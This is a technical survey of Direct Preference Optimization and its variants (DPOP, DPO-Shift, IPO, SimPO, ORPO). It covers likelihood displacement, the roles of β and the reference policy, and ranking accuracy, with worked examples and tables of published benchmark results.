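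Displacement is possible because both responses share the same parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π_θ(y_w|x) and log π_θ(y_l|x). To first order, a small DPO step changes the first log-probability in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l and the second in proportion to g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖². If g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the changes are 1 − 2 = −1 and 2 − 5 = −3, up to a common positive factor. Both responses become less likely, but the gap between their log-probabilities grows by 2 times that factor. In general, the change in the gap is proportional to ‖g_w − g_l‖², so the gap grows unless the gradients are equal. The chosen response becomes less likely whenever g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖², which requires the angle between the gradients to be less than 90°.

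In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculated g_w·g_l for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on test pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and found that it was positive for 71.4% of them. UltraFeedback's responses come from different models answering the same prompt, and some pairs hardly differ. One pair they quote has the single word "Female" as both the chosen and the rejected response.

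Razin and colleagues explain where the probability goes by looking at the network's last layer. The network turns the text so far into a hidden vector and scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of this vector and the token's own vector. Training with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose these are (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first number represents the negative meaning they share. The difference is (0, 2), so the shared meaning cancels out. If "Yes" has the vector (−3, 2), adding this difference to the hidden vector raises the score of "Yes" by 4 and the score of "No" by only 2. "Yes" therefore gains on "No" at every step, even though it isn't in the data.

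For longer responses, the analysis leads to a similarity measure that the team calls the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors at each token of the chosen response, and H_l the same for the rejected one. Then

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients above, and a higher score predicts more displacement. To test this, the team ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by score, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the outcome.

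The most worrying result came from safety training, where DPO made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests even though the only purpose of the training was to make them refuse. The models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most unsafe requests. Each wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and refusals were marked as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts.

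Much of the displacement in general instruction following is probably benign, since DPO has improved many models at this task, as Razin and colleagues point out. But displacement is common. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports falling probabilities for both the chosen and rejected responses in a model with 410 million parameters. *ACPO* (2026) finds the same in models that process images, where the chosen response's implicit reward rose at first and then declined.

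Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute displacement more to interference between examples. They prove that a gradient step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often in the data than the model's implicit rewards predict. A chosen response that appears in only one pair has won every time, so its probability should always rise. It did rise when they trained on one pair, but the probabilities of many chosen responses fell when they trained on a whole dataset. Their theorem covers only each response's effect on its own probability, not its effect on other responses, so it cannot explain Razin and colleagues' one-pair results. Interference between examples probably makes displacement worse, but displacement can occur without it.

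### The NLL term and other remedies

One can remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO on these raised the refusal rates. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher scores than pairs with one of each. This suggests choosing pairs whose answers differ in what one wants to teach. A Swahili answer and an English one differ in language but may share most of their meaning, so their score would depend on how the model's hidden vectors represent language and meaning.

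A more common remedy is to add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term for the chosen response:

L = L_DPO − α log π_θ(y_w|x)

This gives the two policies in the earlier example different losses. The chosen response's log-probability is 7 lower under policy B than under policy A, so with α = 1, policy B's loss is 7 higher.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the added NLL term dominates training. The gradient of log π_θ(y_w|x) has the coefficient βσ(−m) + α. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start of training and the NLL term contributes 1. As the margin grows, DPO's contribution shrinks towards zero while α stays the same. Training then amounts largely to SFT on the chosen responses, and the NLL term has no reference policy to keep the model near its starting point. They plotted the loss for different values of α in a small example.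 At 0.1 or below, it looked much like plain DPO, at 1 it behaved well, and at 10 it pulled the policy far from the reference.

In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the extra NLL term kept refusals from falling, but filtering raised them more. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* tested the term at a weight of 0.03 on Llama 3 8B, using AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with a baseline's. The length-controlled win rate rose from 24.3% to 26.1%, while the uncorrected rate stayed at 21.9%. HyPO, the paper's proposed method, reached 28.8%. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also reports that a method using difficult pairs for SFT outperforms DPO with an NLL term. Both comparisons come from papers promoting a rival method, but the term still looks more like a safeguard than a large improvement.

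Other methods change the DPO margin itself:

- **DPO-Positive (DPOP)** subtracts a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy.
- **DPO-Shift** multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f slightly below 1, so that pushing that response down earns less.
- **Bounded-DPO**, which Cho and colleagues propose, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture, λπ_θ + (1 − λ)π_ref. The mixture can never fall below (1 − λ)π_ref, so there is a limit to what the policy can gain by suppressing the rejected response.

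| Loss at β = 0.1 | Policy A (+2, −3) | Policy B (−5, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DPOP, penalty weight 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

All three prefer policy A. Cho and colleagues consider the DPOP penalty too weak, because the loss can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero while the chosen one's stays low. Because the loss uses logarithms, lowering the rejected probability can change it more than raising the chosen one. If the reference probabilities are 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one, raising the chosen probability to 1 adds only 0.9 to the difference in log-ratios, while cutting the rejected one to 0.001 adds 4.6. The DPO-Shift paper acknowledges a drawback in its method: the more it protects the chosen response, the smaller the margin becomes.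 It recommends keeping f close to 1.

Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that conserves the pair's total probability, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other divergences.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

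The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the team could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference policy. They trained GPT-2-large in 22 runs across DPO, PPO and a simpler baseline, varying the setting that controls this divergence and testing every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that had access to the classifier. This was good evidence that DPO can optimise the RLHF objective, at least on an easy task with a small model.

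The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. When the models always chose the most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. PPO got much worse when sampling was more random. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

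For the third task, dialogue, the team trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses. DPO was the only compute-efficient method that beat the dataset's chosen responses, and it did about as well as generating 128 answers and using a reward model to pick the best. The team also tried a public PPO model but found no settings at which it outperformed the base Pythia model, so they used the best-of-128 method as a stand-in for PPO.

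### DPO against PPO and online methods

PPO has many settings, and tuning them poorly makes it a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues found that PPO improved considerably with large batches, a reference model slowly updated towards the policy, and normalised advantages (an advantage is how much better a response did than expected). With these changes, PPO beat DPO in all their experiments, on both dialogue and code. Their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% of the problems in a set of programming contests when it could submit ten of its 1,000 attempts at each problem. The previous best was 16.4%, from AlphaCode, a larger model.

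The gap is smaller in ordinary conversation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports results on the Anthropic data that Rafailov and colleagues used, with GPT-4 as judge. PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties. I trust these later comparisons more than the 2023 ones because more effort went into PPO, but a lead of this size may not justify PPO's added complexity for a small team.

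Part of PPO's advantage probably comes from training on responses the current policy has just generated, a difference from DPO that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also notes. If the policy drifts towards a bad response under PPO, it will eventually generate that response, and the reward model can then give it a low score.

Online DPO generates new responses during training. In the version that Kim and colleagues analyse, each round trains the policy on the current pairs, makes the result the new reference policy, and generates responses for a person or model to judge. They prove in a simplified setting that the gradient is stronger when high-quality responses are more frequent. Unlike DPO on a fixed dataset, this method requires generation and a judge during training, and a reliable judge may be hard to find in a low-resource language.

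### When the policy cannot express the reward

Displacement involves the path that training takes. Gopalan and colleagues describe another failure, which arises because the network can represent only a limited class of policies. This failure remains even with unlimited data, no labelling errors and a perfect optimiser.

When no policy in the class matches the true reward, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the class can express, which gives the closest fit. The distance is a weighted sum of KL divergences between the real and predicted preferences, one for each pair of responses. Each pair is weighted by its frequency in the data, so the fitted policy can change with the mix of comparisons even when every comparison is sound.

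Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ:

π_θ is proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1)

At θ = 0, the reference policy, each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. Raising θ correctly favours the first response over the third, but it also disfavours the second, which is the best. No value of θ ranks all three correctly by implicit reward. A negative θ gets two of the three comparisons right, and a positive θ gets only one.

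| Comparisons in the data (1 v 2, 2 v 3, 1 v 3) | θ after DPO | Probabilities | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |

DPO improves the policy when the data is balanced, but when most comparisons are between the first and third responses, it makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward below its starting value. RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid this, because the reward model can learn the rewards 1, 2 and 0 regardless of what the policy can express. The second stage then searches the policy class for the policy with the highest score.

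Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an adjustable offset δ and adds δ_w − δ_l to the margin. The offsets absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They could otherwise absorb all of it and leave the policy with nothing to learn, so a penalty pushes them towards values for which the average of δ × ∇log π_ref is zero. To first order, such offsets do not change the policy that RLHF would choose. In the example, this condition means that the first two responses must have equal offsets. The reward (1, 2, 0) then splits into offsets of (1.5, 1.5, 0) and a remainder of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express with θ = −0.5. AuxDPO finds this value even with the unbalanced data and raises the average reward to 1.20.

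The split relies on a linear approximation that is accurate only when β is large. The table uses β = 1, where the exact RLHF optimum is close to θ = −1, with an average reward of 1.42. AuxDPO therefore moves toward the optimum but stops about halfway.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap was smaller, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%. AuxDPO reserved 81 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO. These are the inventors' own tests, and a 12-point gain over DPO from a change to the loss is large enough that I would want another group to reproduce it.

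*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives theoretical support for the diagnosis. It proves that DPO falls short of the best policy by an amount at least proportional to γ, a measure of the size of the misspecification, while the shortfall of RLHF is at most proportional to γ². In its worked case γ is 0.08, so the two bounds scale as 0.08 and 0.006. The result requires a reward model large enough to capture what the policy cannot; if the reward model is too small, the two methods deteriorate at similar rates.

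## What do β and the reference policy control?

DPO requires choosing a value for β and a frozen model to serve as the reference policy. In the RLHF objective behind the loss, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. In the DPO loss, β also scales the margin and so determines how long each preference pair keeps affecting the model.

### How β moves the optimum

The Swahili question from earlier has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

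| β | Correct, in English | Correct, in Swahili | Off topic | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 1.203 |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.808 | 0.010 | 1.798 | 0.587 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.587 | 0.053 | 1.534 | 0.205 |
| 5 | 0.485 | 0.356 | 0.159 | 1.197 | 0.010 |

At β = 5, the optimal policy is still close to the reference policy. It answers in English more often than in Swahili, even though the Swahili answer has twice the reward. At β = 0.1, it gives the Swahili answer more than 99.9% of the time.

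In the formula, r and β appear only as the ratio r/β, so halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. In DPO the judges' choices determine the reward differences. If 73% of judges prefer the Swahili answer to the English one, the two rewards differ by 1 and the optimal log-ratios differ by 1/β. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the Swahili answer over the English one by about 2.7. With β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and with β = 0.01 it is e¹⁰⁰. The usual values of β therefore allow very large changes in the probability of a whole response.

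### When a pair stops contributing

The gap is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The margin is β times the gap, and a pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−β × gap), so β sets how large the gap must become before the pair has little effect on the gradient.

| β | Weight at gap 0 | Weight at gap 20 | Weight at gap 100 | Gap at which the weight is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
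| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00005 | about 0 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00005 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 294 |

Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so small changes to each token can produce a large gap. If both responses have 200 tokens, the gap reaches 29 when every chosen token becomes about 7% more likely and every rejected token about 7% less likely. A gap of 294 requires roughly doubling the probability of every chosen token and halving that of every rejected one. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore lets each pair keep contributing substantially to the gradient until the model has changed far more.

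β also multiplies the whole gradient, so a small β gives a weaker push at the start. This matters less than it seems to, because optimisers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients.

### Values in practice

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Zephyr and Tülu 2, the open models that made DPO popular, kept 0.1. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Liu, Liu and Cohan tested whether 0.1 was a good choice. They started from the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models behind Zephyr and Tülu 2 and trained each on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The table gives length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each answer with its own.

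| β | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

Both models did best with a much smaller β than the standard one, but the safe range was narrow. Tülu 2 scored highest at a β of 0.02. At 0.01 it scored below the untrained model, and at 0.005 it could not write usable text.

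Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in individual tokens. As β fell, the probabilities of a small group of tokens changed far more than the rest. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, so the models wrote longer answers. At β = 0.01, the Mistral model's outputs were 75% longer than before DPO. The KL penalty applies to whole responses, so it does little to prevent extreme changes to a few tokens' probabilities. These results come from one dataset and two models, and the best β differed between the models, so a team adapting a different model should test several values.

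### Adjusting β during training

With a single β, DPO treats obvious and doubtful preferences alike. β-DPO (2024) adjusts β for each batch, raising it when the implicit reward margins are large. TR-DPO (2024) keeps β fixed and periodically moves the reference policy towards the current one. ε-DPO, introduced by Lee, Han and colleagues in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), sets β separately for each pair.

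ε-DPO adjusts β for each preference pair by estimating what the policy would look like if training had used a slightly different β. It approximates a smaller β by moving the policy's token scores a little further from the reference's, and a larger β by moving them a little closer. If the smaller β separates the chosen response from the rejected one better than the current β does, and the larger β separates them worse, ε-DPO lowers β for that pair to β/(1 + ε). If the reverse is true, it raises β to β/(1 − ε). Otherwise β stays the same. The average of these β values over the batch becomes the baseline for the next step.

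On AlpacaEval 2, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 40.3% for DPO, 43.4% for β-DPO, 42.8% and 43.5% for two versions of TR-DPO, and 46.4% for ε-DPO. Lee, Han and colleagues measured only the ε-DPO figure themselves and took the rest from earlier papers, so differences in training could account for some of the gap. They also found that ε-DPO tends to raise β for pairs with small margins, the opposite of β-DPO's rule. If two opposite rules both beat a fixed β, the improvement is hard to attribute to either rule, and much of it might be explained by a poorly tuned fixed β.

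### Why a unanimous preference defeats β

The optimum in the first table assumes a finite difference between rewards. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider the case where judges always prefer one response to the other. The Bradley–Terry model can give a preference a probability of 1 only if the difference between rewards is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero for any positive β.

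The loss leads to the same conclusion, since with one recorded choice per pair it keeps falling as the gap grows. A larger β shrinks the gap needed for a given loss, but the loss still approaches zero only as the gap goes to infinity.

Preference labels in a dataset often agree perfectly, even though people rarely do. If 80% of people prefer a response, three randomly chosen judges will all prefer it 51% of the time, and a label from a single judge can't show any disagreement. Bilingual data can be unanimous by design, when the Swahili response is chosen in every pair.

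Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF avoids some of this because its reward model does not fit the data perfectly. Trainers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can still balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that the KL penalty can lose its influence because of how the objective values preferences. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the average of log(p/(1 − p)), minus the penalty, where p is the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to an alternative. This function has no upper limit. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to it as raising p from 50% to 91%. The paper proposes identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the average of p itself,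 minus the same penalty. The first increase then adds 0.009 and the second adds 0.41. Since p cannot exceed 1, the penalty always retains some influence.

As with DPO, the objective leads to a loss on recorded pairs. With β for the penalty weight (the IPO paper calls it τ), the loss is

L_IPO = ( gap − 1/(2β) )²

The target comes from counting each pair in both orders. In the order (chosen, rejected), the gap should equal 1/β, and in the reverse order it should equal 0. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between these values, at 1/(2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1. If the gap exceeds this target, the gradient reduces it.

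For example, suppose there are only two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and judges always prefer the first. DPO moves the first response's probability towards 1 whatever the value of β. IPO moves it to σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.993 for β = 0.1, 0.622 for β = 1 and 0.525 for β = 5. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test language models, but they confirmed the difference by training small policies with three possible responses and one judgement per pair. DPO put all its probability on the winner for every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large.

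*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* points out that IPO keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities near the reference policy's ratio but does not control the probabilities themselves. Policies A and B from the earlier comparison both have a gap of 5, so with β = 0.1 both have an IPO loss of exactly zero. The loss therefore cannot prevent likelihood displacement.

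### What restrains DPO in practice

The scores that Liu and colleagues measured varied with β even though their data had one judgement per pair. This happened because training stops long before the gap becomes infinite. Practitioners make a few passes through the data with a tiny learning rate, 10⁻⁶ by default in the original paper, and often stop when the validation loss starts to rise. The gradient also shrinks as the gap grows, and β determines how soon. In practice, β therefore limits drift by controlling how fast the model trains rather than where it would end up if training continued indefinitely.

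Shared parameters also help, because the network cannot treat each prompt separately. Two similar prompts with opposite preferences therefore act somewhat like a single prompt on which annotators disagree. This protection disappears when all the preferences favour the same thing, such as when every chosen response is in Swahili.

The restraints seem sufficient for many purposes. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared the main preference losses on base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, tuning each method's settings. IPO had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four cases. Researchers still use IPO, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) builds one of its methods on it because the bounded preferences cannot overwhelm the KL term. But this theoretical advantage has not made IPO a better default for chat models.

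### Choosing the reference policy

The reference policy is normally the SFT model that DPO training starts from, so the log-ratios measure only what preference training has changed. In the original procedure, the SFT model also generates the responses that people compare, so the comparisons cover text the model is likely to produce.

Public datasets usually contain responses from other models, so Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses, then using the result as both the starting point and the reference. This brings the reference closer to the distribution that produced the data, but it does not teach the model which response is better. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on chosen responses alone, and the probability of the rejected responses rose almost as fast as that of the chosen ones.

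Another option is to replace the responses. For their instruction-tuned models, Meng and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had the model write five answers to each. A separate model scored the answers, and the best became the chosen response and the worst the rejected one. This works only if the starting model can write at least one good answer, which is a problem for a model that is weak in Yoruba.

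A stronger reference seems clearly better, since the penalty would then keep the policy close to a better model. Liu and colleagues tried Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scored 20.55 on the same test, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scored 34.40. The table gives the best result over several values of β.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
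|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained. The Mistral models are closely related, and Tülu 2 is based on Llama 2. But two starting models and two references are weak evidence for this rule, and the gain with Llama 3 was under one point.

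The Mistral result may be partly due to the policy imitating the reference. When the reference differs from the starting model, the margins don't all start at zero. Wherever the reference gives the chosen response a higher probability relative to the rejected one than the policy does, the margin is negative, and the loss pushes the policy to close the gap. The best β here was 1, a hundred times the best value when the model was its own reference, and the final score almost matched the reference's.

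Llama 3 and Tülu 2 also tokenise text differently, but the combination still works because the DPO loss uses only each model's log-probability for the whole response.

### What the reference costs

Gopalan and colleagues report that a frozen reference adds about 30 GiB of memory to the 120 GiB that an 8-billion-parameter policy needs. Meng and colleagues found that dropping the reference on eight H100 GPUs reduced peak memory by about 10% and running time by about 20% compared with a standard DPO implementation.

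The trainer can avoid most of this overhead by computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance and then unloading the model. For 64,000 pairs, that means storing 128,000 numbers, or about half a megabyte. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO then needs no more memory than their own method, but they say precomputing is not standard practice.

The saving applies only when the reference is fixed and the loss needs only whole-response log-probabilities. TR-DPO does not qualify because it keeps changing the reference. ε-DPO needs the reference's score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and Lee, Han and colleagues mention storing these scores in advance as a theoretical option. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses averaging 300 tokens, the scores for the same 64,000 pairs would take up about 2.5 terabytes in 16-bit precision.

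### A low loss with the wrong ranking

The DPO loss depends on how the policy has changed from the reference, so it can be low while the policy still considers the rejected response more likely. In the earlier pair, the reference policy makes the rejected English answer e²⁰ times as likely as the chosen Swahili one. If training halves this gap in log-probability from 20 to 10, then with β = 0.1 the margin is 1 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313, but the English answer is still about 22,000 times as likely.

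Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out how low the loss must be for the policy to rank a pair correctly. Let c be the reference policy's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one. The gap must be at least c, which is equivalent to a loss of at most −log σ(βc).

| c | Loss needed at β = 0.1 | Loss needed at β = 0.01 |
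|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.683 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.598 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.313 |

Long responses can easily reach differences of 20 or 100 because the differences add up over tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to correct were also much longer than the easy ones.

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which a policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. In one study, most of the preference-tuned models tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On the validation data of AlpacaFarm, which records several judgements per pair, Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is partly because people tend to choose longer responses, which have lower total probabilities. Zephyr's accuracy rose to 54% when it was measured with the average log-probability per token instead. Llama 2 Chat, which was trained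 with RLHF, scored 40% and 53% on the same two measures.

To see whether the objective or the training was responsible, Chen and colleagues calculated the ranking accuracy of a policy that optimises the objective perfectly. If a share α of judges prefer the chosen response, then

π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = [ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] × ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

With α = 0.73 and β = 0.1, the last factor is e¹⁰, so even the optimal policy ranks the e²⁰ example incorrectly. Over a range of β values, however, the median accuracy for Zephyr under perfect optimisation was 99%. This standard is generous because the calculation treats unanimous votes as almost certain preferences, which makes the factor enormous. According to the IPO argument, those votes should not be trusted in this way.

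Actual training stops far short of that optimum. The team trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked pairs from the training set. In the Pythia run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when validation loss reached its lowest point. The loss fell mostly because DPO widened the margin on pairs that the reference policy already ranked correctly.

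A smaller β raises the policy's ranking accuracy, as expected from the table of required losses. In Liu and colleagues' Mistral experiments, changing β had a large effect on this accuracy but hardly affected the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out pairs.

| β | Implicit reward ranks the pair correctly | Policy ranks the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
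| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

The last row has the best ranking accuracy but a worse AlpacaEval score than any other trained Mistral model. Tülu 2 reached 68.0% at the same β, but its output was degenerate. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern while training Pythia. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was near the reference, but later the win rate fell as ranking accuracy kept improving.

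Ranking accuracy is thus a poor measure of quality. It compares the probabilities of two particular texts, often written by other models, that the policy would almost never generate word for word. A low score matters more when the two responses represent different kinds of behaviour. If a policy still assigns a much higher probability to the English response to a Swahili question than to the Swahili one, it will probably answer in English, however much the Swahili response's probability has risen relative to the reference policy.

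### SimPO

One response to this mismatch is to remove the reference and train on the policy's own probabilities. Simply deleting π_ref from the DPO loss does not work well. Liu and colleagues show that this is equivalent to rewarding the policy for randomness (entropy) instead of for staying near a reference. On Mistral 7B, the best version scored 12.84, against 16.25 for DPO, and its outputs were twice as long.

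SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, written |y|, and requires the chosen response to win by a target amount γ:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

In SimPO, β scales the reward and has nothing to do with a KL penalty, so its values are not comparable with a β of 0.1 in DPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5, with γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

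Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −160, and the rejected one has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −90. The rejected response is e⁷⁰ times more likely as a whole, but the chosen one has a higher average log-probability per token, −0.8 against −0.9. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the quantity inside σ is 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the loss is 0.854 and training continues to favour the chosen response.

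The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates from the comparison by Meng and colleagues. "SFT" is the model before preference training.

| Method | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
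| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

Length normalisation accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the Mistral base model's win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text. Setting γ to zero instead lowered the win rate to 16.8%. Raising γ kept improving reward accuracy on held-out pairs, but the win rate fell beyond a certain point.

SimPO's reward, the average log-probability of a response, matches generation less closely than some papers suggest, because models sample one token at a time from their ordinary probabilities. Chen and colleagues note that nobody knows how to sample from the length-normalised version. Meng and colleagues justify the average by saying that it approximates what guides generation, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) likewise presents the match between reward and likelihood as SimPO's advantage over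 DPO.

Removing the reference also removes the explicit limit on drift. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence stayed reasonably small, which they attribute to a low learning rate and varied data, but they warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) points out that SimPO's loss widens the difference between the chosen and rejected responses without controlling the probability of either, so both probabilities can fall.

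SimPO keeps pushing the chosen response further ahead of the rejected one after the lead reaches the target set by γ. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which studies confident errors after preference training, describes this push as lasting until the lead reaches γ/β. But at that lead the quantity inside σ is zero, so the weight is still one half, and it approaches zero only as the lead grows further. The continued push strengthens the paper's main point that SimPO, like DPO, can keep making a model more confident whether or not the chosen answer is true.

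### ORPO

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one stage. It adds a small penalty for the rejected response to the ordinary SFT loss:

L_ORPO = −log P(y_w|x) − λ log σ( log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x) )

P is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and the odds are P/(1 − P). For the two responses above, P is 0.449 and 0.407, the log-odds differ by 0.175, and the preference term is 0.610. With λ = 0.1, which Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, that term contributes 0.061 to the loss and the SFT term contributes 0.8, so most of the training signal comes from imitating the chosen response.

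ORPO is attractive because it needs fewer computing resources than standard DPO. It can start from a base model, needs no reference policy, and takes half as many forward passes per batch. Hong and colleagues used a reward model to compare ORPO with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. ORPO won 41.7% of comparisons at 125 million parameters, 49.4% at 350 million and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. However, its answers to the same prompt were more alike than DPO's.

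Some of the DPO baselines were weak. Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the output of the Llama 2 model they trained with SFT and DPO. With tuned settings, DPO beat ORPO in all four columns of the SimPO comparison. Liu and colleagues also found that DPO beat ORPO when they lowered β. Their Mistral model scored 16.25, while ORPO scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. ORPO had previously beaten Zephyr, which used DPO with β = 0.1.

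### Where the methods stand

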